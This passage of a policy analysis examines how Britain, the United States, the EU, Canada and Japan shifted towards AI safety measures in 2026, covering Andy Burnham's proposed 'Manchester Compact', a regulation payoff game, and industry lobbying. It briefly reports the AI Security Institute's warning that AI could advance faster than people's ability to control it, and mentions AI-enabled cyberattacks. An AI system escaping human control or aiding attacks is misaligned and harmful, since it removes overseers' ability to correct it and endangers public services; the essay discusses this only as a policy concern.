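Burnham's language became much stronger on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Less than two years earlier,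 Peter Kyle had promised on Labour's behalf to reject the doomsayers.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
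- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute will propose technical standards to go with them. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. His office didn't say how much of that was for testing.

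Burnham did not offer an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants common international principles before further national legislation, and that the government has set no timetable for a bill. If he waits for the Manchester summit, Labour will have gone more than three years without keeping its manifesto promise. He conceded, however, that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

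The government is pressing ahead with a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would impose binding duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers. Burnham admitted that it doesn't fully deal with AI. The bill would regulate only the organisations that might be attacked.

Ministers have remained reluctant to legislate since Starmer left office. In September Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law, and on 20 November the government replied by emphasising the role of existing regulators, much as Baroness Lloyd had done in June. Kanishka Narayan was Starmer's minister for AI opportunities when he gave evidence to the committee in February (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In December he was still a minister, now responsible for AI under Burnham, and was advising people to open a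 second bank account in case of cyberattacks (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

A government could reasonably put an international agreement first, because a developer might leave Britain's small market to avoid costly rules that apply only there. But a government that didn't want to pass a law could make the same argument. The plan also depends on countries that may not want it. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, describes American reservations, China's own ambitions, and disagreements inside the British government.

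Britain is a less clear case than the United States because its prime minister changed. But Burnham's own account suggests that he changed his mind in office, rather than arriving more concerned about AI safety than Starmer was. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and found it "unbelievable" how much the issue had grown in importance since July. A new leader may still have found it easier to change the government's language.

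### Brussels, Ottawa and Tokyo

| | In office during 2026 | Main movement | Binding duties on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Republicans | Voluntary testing and accord; incident reporting declared an obligation | None with stated penalties |
| **Britain** | Labour, with a new prime minister | Plan for an international code; more money for testing and cyber defence | No |
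| **European Commission** | Same president | Delay for high-risk uses; more powers for the AI Office | Yes, under the existing Act |
| **Canada** | Liberals | More money promised for its institute; online safety rules planned | No |
| **Japan** | LDP | Draft bill with safety duties and penalties | Only if parliament passes it |

All five governments took at least one step towards safety in 2026. Japan went furthest towards new binding rules, under the same conservative party that had dropped them in 2024. But the EU and Japan each loosened other rules in 2026, so the year was not a simple reversal of 2025.

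### Perceived danger as a further cause

Under the partisan explanation, policy should have moved little without a change of party, so the American order counts against it as a general account of AI policy. Its defenders can point to the model in which parties revise their aims after experience. But the experience here, AI's growing ability to cause harm, moved a Republican president and a Labour prime minister in the same direction. Partisanship is still visible in the American texts, as when Trump opened his order by boasting that he had slashed the previous administration's constraints.

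Competition with China didn't ease either. Trump withdrew the May draft because of China, and the leading Chinese developers were only months behind. Competition and growth alone gave Washington no obvious reason to start asking for models before their release, but officials had changed their view of what those models could do.

The dates support the view that policy moved in response to specific AI capabilities. In February 2026, the New Delhi declaration still didn't mention safety. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's capabilities in April, and within two months Trump had signed an order focused on those capabilities. The G7 leaders' statement from Evian was similarly narrow. A general revival of interest in AI safety would more likely have brought back all the concerns raised at Bletchley.

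Britain is a less clear case. Burnham's warning on 30 November came days after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which the government was treating as AI-enabled. He had announced his G20 plan two months before that, so the attack could have strengthened his language but not started the policy. He also said that reports of AI-assisted attacks in November outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown, and some of the rise may come from organisations reporting more. Still, ministers' belief that the danger was growing matters more for explaining policy than how well they had measured it.

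Competition between countries may partly explain the concern about danger, especially in Trump's June order. Governments want early access to powerful models partly so that they can use them before their rivals do. The order also tells officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools to defend themselves, and Adam Thierer of R Street called it a win for the "military-industrial complex". Competition is a weaker explanation for the accord, which also covers biological and chemical dangers, and for Burnham's fear of AI that people can't control, since a country gains nothing by being the first to build it.

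The regulation game helps to separate the two. In its original payoffs, each government got 2 if neither regulated and 1 if it regulated alone. Suppose that governments come to fear an accident or a wave of attacks, and the 2 falls to 0.5 while the other payoffs stay the same. Each government is now better off regulating alone than if neither regulates, but it still gets the highest payoff, 4, when only its rival regulates. Each therefore has a reason to regulate if its rival won't, but would prefer that the rival do it.

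This assumes that a country's own rules protect it, which is more realistic for the United States, where most of the leading developers are, than for Britain. An accident with an American model would harm Britain whatever British law required, so a frightened British government would want an international agreement even if it was willing to legislate at home.

Public opinion is a rival explanation. AI became a major issue in the November elections, and Trump signed the accord with the companies five weeks before the vote. Politicians often act before voters punish them, so the campaign may have influenced the accord. The June order is harder to explain this way. It looks more like the work of security officials, because its classified tests of cyber capabilities did little to address voters' worries about jobs and data centres.

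The timing fits American influence better in 2026 than it did in 2025. Burnham set out his plan in September and Japan's government outlined its bill in November, both after Trump's June order. But Carney published his strategy two days after that order, much too soon to be a response, and the LDP had begun to discuss penalties in April. Burnham and the Japanese government also want to go further than Washington does. If Burnham were following the United States, he would have little reason to pursue a compact that the Americans have reservations about.

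### What happens when companies ask for rules

The structural explanation shows why the new American measures and most of the British ones require so little of developers, which fear alone doesn't explain. A government that is frightened of AI but still wants growth, investment and a lead over China will look for safety measures that don't slow developers down. Sacks praised the June order because it seemed to be such a measure.

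Industry power is harder to judge as an explanation because AI companies no longer agreed on policy. OpenAI, which had complained about state AI laws in 2025, endorsed the Illinois law in 2026. In a November essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to pace frontier development, IBTimes UK reports. Musk and Zuckerberg, by contrast, had fought even a voluntary scheme.

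A developer can have self-interested reasons to want binding rules. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it prefers a rule that covers both. Governments face the same problem with each other. A large developer can also afford audits more easily than a small one, so rules can protect it from competitors, as Vance suggested in Paris. And supporting legislation in principle commits a developer to little. OpenAI still opposed the more demanding plan in Massachusetts.

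Whatever the motives behind them, these requests change what the theory predicts. If governments simply gave leading developers what they asked for, Anthropic's support should have made binding rules more likely, and the White House should have had less reason to insist on voluntary ones. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he told MPs that legislation would have to wait. In 2026 companies were more successful at weakening measures than at obtaining them. This is consistent with Lindblom's account of industry power, in which governments worry about investment as a whole, so one company's willingness to accept a law doesn't reassure them about the rest.
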